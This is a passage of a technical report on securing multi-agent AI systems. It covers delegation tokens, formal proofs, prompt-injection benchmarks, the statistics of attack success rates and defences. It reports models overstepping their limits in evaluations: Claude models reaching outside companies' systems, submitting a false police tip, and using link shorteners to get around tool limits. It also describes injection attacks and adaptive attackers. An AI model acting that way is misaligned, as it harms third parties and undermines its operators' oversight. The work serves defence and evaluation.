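|---|---|---|
| Support manager | Support agent | Redirect any of the firm's parcels today |
| Support agent | Delivery company's agent | Redirect parcel 41 to one stated address today |
| Delivery company's agent | Routing tool | Make that redirection once, within a minute |

The delivery company can check every signature and confirm that each permission is narrower than the last. All these checks still pass if parcel 41 is Ben's and a hostile ticket supplied the address. The tokens prove that the firm let its agent redirect parcels and that the agent requested this redirection, but not that the agent's reason was legitimate.

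Narrowing a token's access before the agent reads the ticket can still limit the damage. A first token that covered only the logged-in customer's parcels would have protected Ben.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, the common standard for exchanging tokens, can record the whole chain of actors, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that it does not require the infrastructure to narrow permissions at each hop. Silverlock notes that an authorization server can issue a narrower permission if its policy provides for it. Silverlock also recommends binding tokens to a key, so that a thief needs the key as well as the token. In the standard Silverlock cites, the proof of possession covers a web request's method and address but not its body, which might contain a parcel number.

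*AIP*'s reference software rejected all 600 attacks in its designers' tests and checks a simple token in 0.049 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. It is harder to enforce a permission that only one agent may use. If the firm authorises a single refund and its agent passes that permission to two others, both receive valid tokens. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) explains that narrowing the permission cannot by itself determine who owns the refund, so somebody has to keep a shared record of its use.

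Permissions also have to end, but Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, says that connected organisations have no standard way to learn that one of them has revoked a credential. Kolhe cites a 2025 breach in which one affected company heard about the revocation three days late. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, but the same gap appears in the example, where the delivery company may honour the token until midnight even if the firm discovers the hostile ticket at noon.

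A check at the start of a task is not enough either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that revocation must interrupt agents already at work, and warns of delegates that keep running after their supervisor is shut down. Revocation is harder when customers share an agent, because another customer's valid request may depend on it. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a scheme that removes a single link in a chain of authorisation and keeps a shared agent available as long as another independent chain still authorises it.

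### What a proof for the whole chain would need

To prove that a ticket cannot cause an unapproved effect anywhere along the chain, the firm would first have to add every shared store to the model, including the tracker, each agent's memory, shared files and caches. In Silverlock's example of a cache leak, an agent computes an answer with Alice's permissions and reuses it for Bob, who is not allowed to see the underlying data. Silverlock doesn't think anyone can yet build complete access control for an agent that serves several people with different permissions.

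Every transfer would also have to preserve the labels, and the receiver would have to act on them. At the firm, the tracker needs a label field that the support agent cannot edit, and "untrusted" must mean the same thing in the coding agent's rules as in the support agent's. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) presents a tool that checks handovers between agent protocols, including whether permissions grow and whether the record of origin continues.

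If a system keeps every label, labels accumulate as data passes through more agents, until the system blocks most useful actions. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this and found that the loss of usefulness depends strongly on how the agents are connected, with correlations as high as 0.96. A firm could therefore recover some of the lost usefulness by changing how its agents are connected before it relaxes any rules.

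Finally, a named party would have to vouch for the content at each hop, because a token covers only authority. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that a signature from a known maintainer could justify less restrictive labels on documentation or code. The signature would identify who vouches for the text, but the maintainer could still have pasted in something hostile without noticing.

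Zheng and Yang come closest to a theorem of this kind. They prove that every protected effect has a valid chain of evidence, even if an attacker controls the planning model, provided that seven conditions hold:

1. The chain starts from an authenticated grant.
2. Each component receives the guarantees it relies on.
3. Every change to a security-relevant field has independently checked evidence.
4. Permissions never grow without a new grant, and an untrusted value can fill a protected field only if a trusted validator has released that exact value for that field.
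5. The final permit names the exact action.
6. The system that carries out the action checks that the permit is current and unused.
7. No route avoids that check.

The third condition deals with a gap that signatures leave open. Suppose a gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9" and another component replaces the name with an account number. An attacker who controls that component can insert the wrong account and still sign the result correctly. CONTINUITY therefore requires a trusted directory to sign the match between the name and the account.

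In tests, CONTINUITY allowed none of 2,560 attacks to cause a harmful effect, while the best partial combination of controls allowed 65.6%. The tests did not use a language model. The researchers generated the attacks from 32 kinds of fault they had defined themselves, and they describe the results as checks that the software conforms to the design. The theorem also assumes that the people and programs that issue grants and release values can be trusted. If the firm's validator releases a harmful setting from a ticket, the chain of evidence will be complete and the change will go through.

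### What Authenticated Workflows proves

In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) make the broader claim that their system is the first complete trust layer for companies' agents. Every agent and tool has its own key. The caller signs each call together with its arguments and the name of the policy that governs it, and the receiver checks the signature and the policy before acting. When a task crosses from one agent framework to another, the policies combine by intersection, so the second framework cannot permit what the first forbids.

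The paper's main theorem rules out undetected access that the policy does not authorise, assuming that attackers cannot break the cryptography, the central registry and policy store are sound, and nobody can bypass or corrupt the checks. It does not cover calls that an injection causes if the policy authorises them. In the paper's example, a poisoned document makes the model request a file of credentials. The request has a valid signature, and the system blocks it only because the policy forbids access to that file.

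The coding agent would also sign a harmful production change suggested in a hostile issue. The policy language allows the firm to block this by requiring a signed approval of that exact change. Without such a rule, the change would satisfy the theorem.

| Needed for the whole chain | What the lemmas establish |
|---|---|
| Every shared store is in the model | Every access crosses one of four boundaries (prompts, tools, data or context), according to a list of operations that the researchers drew up; stores that agents reach by other routes fall outside the assumptions |
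| Labels survive and both sides honour them | Later changes to stored context are detectable; no lemma tracks which values came from untrusted text |
| A named party vouches for each hop | A registered party signs each call, which vouches for its authority but not for the origin of its content |

The 174 test cases are separate evidence, but weaker than 174 distinct attacks would be, because they repeat 11 attack patterns, in 18 variants, across different frameworks and settings. The system blocked every attack and no legitimate request. But Rajagopalan and Rao wrote no explicit tests for attacks involving several agents, so the results provide no direct evidence about a chain like the firm's. For those attacks, they rely on a lemma that each checkpoint works independently.

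## What attack tests can and cannot show

The firm's November logs cannot show what its agents would have done with a different ticket. In an attack test, testers plant a hostile instruction, run the agent and look at what changed. The result is easy to interpret if an attack succeeds, but much harder if every attack fails.

### How an injection test works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark behind many of the results so far, is the standard example. It has four simulated environments with tools that read and change stored data. A tester can plant text in parts of that data, such as the body of an email. Each environment has user tasks, which are ordinary requests such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, which are attackers' goals such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same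 environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack messaging | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

An attack could fail because the agent never opened the email that contained it. Each user task therefore comes with a correct sequence of tool calls, which testers use to plant the attack where the agent will read it. After the run, one short program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

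A test produces three figures:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- attack success rate, the share of test cases in which it achieves the attacker's goal

The attack success rate means little without the other two, since an agent that does nothing has a rate of zero. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) rescored AgentDojo's published runs with GPT-4o on 76 of the tasks. A classifier that looks for injections cut attack success from 45.7% to 7.9%, but benign utility fell from 67.1% to 42.1%. When a model instead picked the relevant tools before the agent started, attack success was 6.5% and benign utility was 69.7%.

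An agent can also score well on an attack test because it is incompetent. In AgentDojo's first results, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when they try. A tester can check for this by directly asking the agent to carry out that goal. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* with a small model that had resisted every attack on its office tasks, and found that it could achieve only three of the six goals when asked.

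The imaginary firm could copy this design. Its user tasks would be ordinary tickets, and its injection tasks would be an unapproved production change and an email containing another customer's record. To check whether a task succeeded, the firm would inspect the configuration system and the mail gateway, not the agents' replies. It would have to run both agents together, because a test of the support agent alone might score a misleading issue as harmless.

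### Results from August and September 2026

The lowest recent attack success rates come from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Its 1,804 attacks cover 37 scenarios. They come from public competitions and were chosen because they worked against several models. Anthropic's September system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

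| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their special protections against injection. However, Anthropic's other safety classifiers were active and sent about 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model.

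Gray Swan also has an automated attacker called Shade, which improves with training. It trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then had 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the new models. The "probes" in this table are Anthropic's detectors, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
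|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

So the model that did best against a fixed list of attacks did worst of these three against a trained attacker. In coding, Fable 5.1's rate on the fixed list was only 0.3% after 15 attempts. Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely know the exact task or can make 200 attempts unnoticed.

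A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic adds that the model is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, an automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the user is the attacker. When the instructions were hidden in material that the agent read, the average success rate was 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for the related model Luna. A firm whose agent reads customers' tickets needs the figure for hidden instructions, which for Sol is about 75 times the figure for direct attempts.

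An attack success rate from one test does not carry over to another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's later system card gives 4.8%, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks and the test conditions had changed. The rate also depends on the setting. The technology site VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through the screen, the attacker had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

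Buyers also can't compare companies that don't publish their test results. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests in four settings, while OpenAI reported a single score, against known attacks in one setting. Google had published no results for its Gemini 3 models.

### What a clean test says about the true rate

Suppose each attack succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attacks in a test fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

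(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the bound 3/n, where n is the number of attacks, is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. If the true success rate were above this bound, all n attacks would fail less than 5% of the time. After 1,000 attacks without a success, the firm can therefore rule out success rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower rates.

With a few successes, the bound is the rate at which so few would turn up only 5% of the time. In the banking tests of LLMbda, two attacks in 1,296 succeeded. If λ is the expected number of successes, then to a close approximation:

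e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.05

This gives λ ≈ 6.30, and 6.30 ÷ 1,296 is about 0.49%, roughly three times the observed rate of 0.15%.

| Test result | 95% upper bound on the rate | Successes expected in 10,000 exposures at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 13.9% | 1,391 |
| 0 of 129 | 2.3% | 230 |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.30% | 30 |
| 2 of 1,296 | 0.49% | 49 |
| 0 of 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |

An exposure here means one hostile text that the agent reads. At LLMbda's observed rate, 10,000 exposures would produce about 15 successes, with about a one in five million chance of producing none. The second row shows The Decoder's headline result, in which no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a good result, but it is compatible with a success rate of one in 44.

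The bound for LLMbda is also too low for most purposes. Both successful attacks were against GPT-5.2, so a firm using that model should start from 2 in 432, which gives an upper bound of about 1.5%. Even this bound treats three runs of the same task and attack as independent. If an attack fails once because the agent's plan doesn't use the tool the attack needs, it will probably fail in the other two runs for the same reason.

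### Attackers who choose their trials

The formula also assumes that the firm will face attacks drawn from the same pool as the test, which is a larger problem. Suppose one hostile ticket in 100,000 works against the support agent. There is a 99% chance that a thousand tickets drawn at random would all fail, and the firm would then correctly report an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. But an attacker who finds a ticket that works can send it every day, and may succeed almost every time.

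Shade's results show signs of this kind of clustering. With the probes on, 2.05% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios. Shade broke only 18, and in those an average of about 4.6% of attempts succeeded. An attacker who can tell which tasks are weak will concentrate on those.

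Any reported rate therefore has to include the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 against Shade, which were 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. The firm would learn very little from the first figure alone about an attacker who can open a hundred tickets.

Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a weak defence that stops any specific attack, and designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add attacks aimed at a particular defence. They also describe a stricter score, which counts a defence as failing a test case if any attack in a collection succeeds. Most studies have nevertheless used AgentDojo's ready-made attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues (2025) defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Against most of the defences,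 these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

### Failures along a chain

A hostile ticket has to get past two agents before it can change production. If each agent obeys 1% of hostile texts, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only one ticket in 10,000 gets through. But the correct calculation is:

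P(both obey) = P(first obeys) × P(second obeys, given that the first did)

The second factor may be far above 1% if both agents run the same model, because a text that has fooled the model once is more likely than a typical text to fool it again. Suppose 1% of hostile tickets always fool that model and the rest never do. If the instruction survives when the ticket is rewritten as an issue, every ticket that fools the support agent also fools the coding agent, and 100 of every 10,000 hostile tickets reach production instead of one.

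Intermediate cases follow a simple rule. Give each text its own probability p of working, the same at both steps, and let μ be the average of p over all texts. If the two steps are otherwise independent, then:

P(both obey) = μ² + variance of p

Multiplying the averages gives only μ², which is wrong unless every text is equally likely to work, and the results from Shade suggest that their chances differ a great deal. The support agent may drop the instruction when it writes the issue, which would lower the second probability, but the firm would have to test the whole chain to measure that.

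Using two different models may help, but not enough to justify multiplying their failure rates, because Gray Swan was able to fill its benchmark with attacks that transfer between models. The same caution applies to a detector placed in front of a model. Anthropic describes its probes and its classifier for dangerous tool calls as two layers that an attack would have to defeat independently. The probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions, but a firm still shouldn't multiply their failure rates unless someone has tested them together. Adding the probes reduced the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 by 78%, but the number of broken scenarios by only 42%.

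### An adaptive test of rules outside the model

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke worked on the model or the text it reads. Rules enforced outside the model might resist attacks better, because an attacker who manipulates the model still has to get a forbidden call past ordinary software. Narisetty and colleagues tested this in June on Progent, in which a model writes rules for each task and software checks every tool call against them. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, both as the agent and to write the rules. Their adaptive attack targeted the rule writer, the only part of Progent that an injection could influence.

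| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, attack success | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messaging, attack success | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work, attack success | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up against the adaptive attack, which did worse on average than the standard one, but the percentages rest on few successes. The researchers used eight user tasks from each environment and ran each case three times, giving 480 attacked runs per condition. The percentages work out at about 17 successes for the standard attack and 13 for the adaptive one. The adaptive attack roughly doubled the successes in banking, from about 4 to 8, and the fall in the average comes entirely from Slack. The three repetitions agree closely, but they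 repeat the same 160 cases with the model's randomness turned off, so their agreement is not evidence about other tasks or attacks.

The attack may also have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the changes meant to persuade the rule writer made the agent itself less likely to obey. They tried one hand-written design, and did not test attacks that were automatically optimised or that used only calls Progent already allows. The latter should worry the firm most, because its support agent is allowed to write issues. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, and they acknowledge that one weak attack on one weak model does not establish that such defences are fundamentally stronger.

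### Auditing calls against a plan

Shavit's own defence, from November, gives the model a smaller role. A model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes a plan listing the tools the task should need, any argument values the request fixes, and any necessary order. An injection cannot add to the plan because the model writes it once, before the agent has read anything untrusted. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan, typically in about six microseconds.

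For example, a user asks who else is invited to an event and wants a summary. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an injected instruction, and the agent tries to send an email, which the audit blocks because sending email is not in the plan.

Shavit replayed AgentDojo's recorded runs with GPT-4o and counted an attack as stopped if the audit would have flagged its first malicious call. On 76 tasks set aside for testing, each part of the plan reduced attack success but also flagged more harmless work.

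| What the audit checks | Attack success | Ordinary tasks with at least one flagged call |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | none |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The full audit cuts the success rate of attacks by about 93%, mostly through the list of tools. Some disruption to ordinary tasks is hard to avoid, because at least 15% of them needed a tool that the plan had left out. Shavit recovered some of the lost work by letting through calls that only read the user's own data, since the harm nearly always came at a later step that wrote or sent something. With that exception and no check on order, the audit blocked 8.8% of ordinary tasks outright, and 4.3% of attacks reached a harmful step. The audit still had to cover fetching web pages, since that can leak data.

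A second model can review the flagged calls. Its input includes the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but not what any tool returned. In the full audit, it released 23 of 73 harmless calls and one of 238 malicious ones. The malicious call was an email search that the user's task might also have needed. Shavit did not test attacks written to get past the audit or to make the second model release a malicious call, although an attacker can influence the call arguments in that model's input.

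Replaying old runs can make the audit look more secure than it is, because a live agent might find another route after a block. It can also make the audit look more disruptive than it is, because a live agent might finish the task some other way. Shavit therefore built a live version and ran a pilot with a newer model, GPT-5.2. Without any defence, the agent read the planted text in all 20 runs but never followed it. That left no attacks for the audit to stop, so Shavit did not run the defended version. The 93% figure thus describes protection for an older agent that was more likely to follow injected instructions. The pilot does not show that GPT-5.2 needs no protection, because 0 of 20 is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%.

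The audit also assumes that the request can be trusted. The support agent's request is in effect the ticket, so the firm would have to base the plan on the agent's fixed job of answering tickets instead. That plan would include writing issues, so the audit would allow the call that carries a hostile instruction towards production.

### Can training and detectors ever be enough?

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, and is also sceptical of the usual remedies. Training a model to rank instructions above data, marking the data, and detecting attacks all impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself does not make. Lists of forbidden phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. David C still recommends techniques that make attacks harder, but warns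 buyers about any product said to "stop" injection. The main protection should come from ordinary software that limits what the system can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

David C also passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the support agent handling Ana's ticket could look up her record and email her, but could not write to a tracker whose instructions the coding agent follows.

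Others have been more pessimistic. In August 2025, the security specialist Bruce Schneier said, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI has said that injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. But Debenedetti and colleagues thought that stopping stronger adaptive attacks would probably take major advances in models' ability to tell instructions from data, which implies that training might work if it produced such advances.

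The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 is hopeful, and measured attack success rates have fallen. Attacks from a fixed list that had worked against several models now succeed against Fable 5.1 about once in a thousand attempts. David C explains why nobody can offer a guarantee, but the argument does not limit how rare successful attacks could become. Narisetty and colleagues likewise claim only that defences inside the model provide no guarantee, not that they always fail.

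Much of the disagreement is therefore about how low an attack's success rate must be. A rate of one in a thousand might be acceptable for an assistant that summarises news for one person. But the support agent reads text from anyone who opens a ticket, and one success could break the live service. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, but this helps only if somebody is watching. David C advises firms to look out for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. The firm's harness must therefore log refused calls, which SWE-agent's does not. Even with good monitoring, a firm that relies only on the model and its detectors cannot claim that a hostile ticket will never work, because a trained attacker broke 18 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 with the probes on.

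### When a test is a proof

The firm's claim that injected instructions cannot spread between systems covers every ticket anyone could write, so one successful attack refutes it, and the tester needs no sample size or confidence bound. The tested agents must have the same models, tools and permissions as the ones the claim describes, and the evidence must come from the system that changed, not from the agent's own account.

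To show that the ticket caused the agent's behaviour, the tester also needs runs without the planted text. Shavit, for instance, did not count a call as malicious if the agent made the identical call in the run without an attack. Several comparisons are better than one because a model's behaviour varies from run to run. A breach of the firm's written policy F-1 is easier to show, because any unapproved production change breaches it, whatever the cause.

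A successful attack can also expose a mistake in a formal proof's assumptions. If a test ticket causes an unapproved change despite a proof that no ticket can, the running system differs from the one modelled in the proof. Perhaps a call bypassed the gateway, or some data arrived with the wrong label.

Once the firm repairs the flaw, the attack's earlier success no longer disproves a claim about the new version. Replaying the same ticket shows only that the attack in that ticket now fails. Testing can prove a claim about all cases only if it covers every case, which is possible for some parts of the system. For example, a gateway rule might depend only on which of eight fault types an issue has and whether an engineer has approved the change. Such a rule has 16 possible inputs and always gives the same answer to each, so 16 tests establish what it does. Tests cannot cover every possible ticket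 text, and a model may answer the same ticket differently tomorrow.

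## Incidents, surveys and audit rules in deployed systems

Several AI agents acted on real companies' and agencies' systems during tests in 2026, although nobody had planted hostile text for them. These cases are relevant to the access claim because the agents reached or changed things their operators had not intended. If an agent obeys planted text, the propagation claim fails, but the access claim may still be true. The difference also matters when a firm chooses its defences, because a detector for injected instructions will find nothing when an agent exceeds its authority on its own.

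### A test network with an open internet connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. According to its prompt, the model had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, both believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected.

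On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and accessed production systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own runs on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January.

| Model | What it reached | Time until Anthropic found it |
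|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of production data | Less than four months |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems that ran its code, and through one of them a security company's infrastructure | Less than four months |
| An internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | Less than four months |
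| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | About seven months |

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the activity.

One successful connection from a test machine to an outside address would have disproved the belief that the agents had no internet access. Anthropic lists careful validation of every internet path among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. The sentence in the prompt described the connection but did nothing to block it, so it was not evidence about the network. Real-time monitoring could also have helped, because each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

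The fourth incident shows that a review of which runs had internet access can itself get that wrong. The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have had internet access, but the automated search that selected them missed a set of runs that also had it. Anthropic noticed the missed runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and Anthropic found no other case of similar severity.

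The second result is stronger because the search didn't depend on knowing in advance which runs had a connection. But it depends on transcripts, so it could miss a connection that left no trace in them. Complete network logs from a separate system would be better evidence.

### Why the agent's explanation was weak evidence

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had said they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

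Some of the evidence comes from re-running the models from points in the original transcripts. When researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued the attack in most of the re-runs, so its first stop may have been luck. An auditor shouldn't treat one well-behaved run as evidence of a limit on access.

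Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that can block actions during a run reliably caught these behaviours.

The models ran without the cyber safeguards that accompany Anthropic's released products, so the incidents don't show how often a deployed agent would do the same. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was correct, so they could behave differently on real systems.

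### When internet access is intentional

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test deliberately allowed internet access and ran with the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute ran the test in July and published its report on 4 August. Internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests.

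Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this deliberate access with the accidental access in its own tests. The two cases call for different evidence. In Anthropic's tests, the claim that the agent had no internet access was false, and a network check would have exposed the error. The same check would have found nothing wrong in the institute's test, where the agent was meant to have access. The institute needed a rule about which parts of the internet the agent could affect, and a control outside the model to enforce it.

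The imaginary firm has a similar gap if the support agent's entry in its access list is only "sends email", because the entry would still be accurate if the agent emailed a stranger. The firm therefore names permitted recipients in its policies.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip through the public form, which required no special access.

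| Date | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The September date comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which cites a local news station. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the police learned of the tip from Anthropic. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

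Anthropic's logs and the police website each held a separately written record of the tip, which met the basic requirement for comparing the two accounts. But nobody at Anthropic noticed its log entry for 72 days, and the police didn't know there was anything to look for. A firm that keeps excellent logs also has to decide who reads them and how often.

Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reported that the White House was requiring AI companies to report security incidents. Because a company can report only what it has found, a reporting rule could have removed at most nine of the 81 days before the police heard about the tip.

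The wording of Anthropic's instructions would also have made compliance hard to audit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and making "destructive" submissions, but allowed it to submit forms. An auditor would have had to judge whether a false tip counts as "destructive". If the instructions had instead banned submitting forms on sites outside an approved list, an auditor could have checked compliance directly against network records, and a gateway could have enforced the ban.

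The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or reached data that its owner had restricted to people with a token or a paid fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages, so an access list based on that tool's stated limits would have been wrong. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

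Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. It has still turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Other developers have similar problems. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in its models in September.

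### An instruction that crossed from a public repository

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a reported case on GitHub in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents.

The agent's credential already covered the private repositories. With the broad token that Parkinson and colleagues describe, an agent connected through GitHub's MCP server can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. An accurate access list would have included both the private repositories and the ability to publish. Each call could therefore have passed a permission check, even though the sequence of calls made private data public.

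| | Anthropic's test environments | The GitHub case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected access | A simulated network only | Repositories that the user can access |
| What happened | Agents reached outside companies' systems | The agent published private material |
| Hostile text involved | No | Yes |
| Claim that failed | Access | Propagation |

To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools for that repository. Parkinson and colleagues say that a token limited to that access would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the one after that might involve a second repository. A firm that doesn't want to issue a new token for each task will be tempted to keep the broad one.

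The imaginary firm's path from tickets to production is similar, because the coding agent already has permission to make the harmful change. An auditor who checks only for calls outside an agent's permissions would miss both cases.

### How many permissions organisations actually use

Parkinson and colleagues cite two measurements that suggest excess permissions were common before AI agents came into use. In one vendor's analysis of several cloud services, identities (the accounts of people and software) used only 1% of their permissions. Another study found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated sequences of programming tasks) had more permissions than they needed.

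The cloud figure is the share of permissions that go unused, including some that an identity may need later. The workflow figure is the share of workflows with any excess permission, so a workflow with one unnecessary permission counts the same as one with fifty. Neither figure is specific to AI agents.

If a firm gives an agent an existing account with a typical set of cloud permissions, the agent's logs may show only a tiny part of what it could do. An agent that used 1% of its permissions would leave 99 unused for every one in its logs. A month without incidents would be little evidence of what could happen if it used the others.

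Agents can also choose a more privileged tool when a less privileged one would suffice. Parkinson and colleagues cite tests of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents did this in more than 30% of cases. Asking users for approval each time may not solve the problem. One vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, so the prompts rarely stopped anything. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the high approval rate isn't evidence that users were careless.

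Parkinson and colleagues propose giving an agent a small set of permanent permissions and lending it more for limited periods. Each loan draws on a budget, and its price rises as the agent gets closer to holding a forbidden combination. They multiply the price by:

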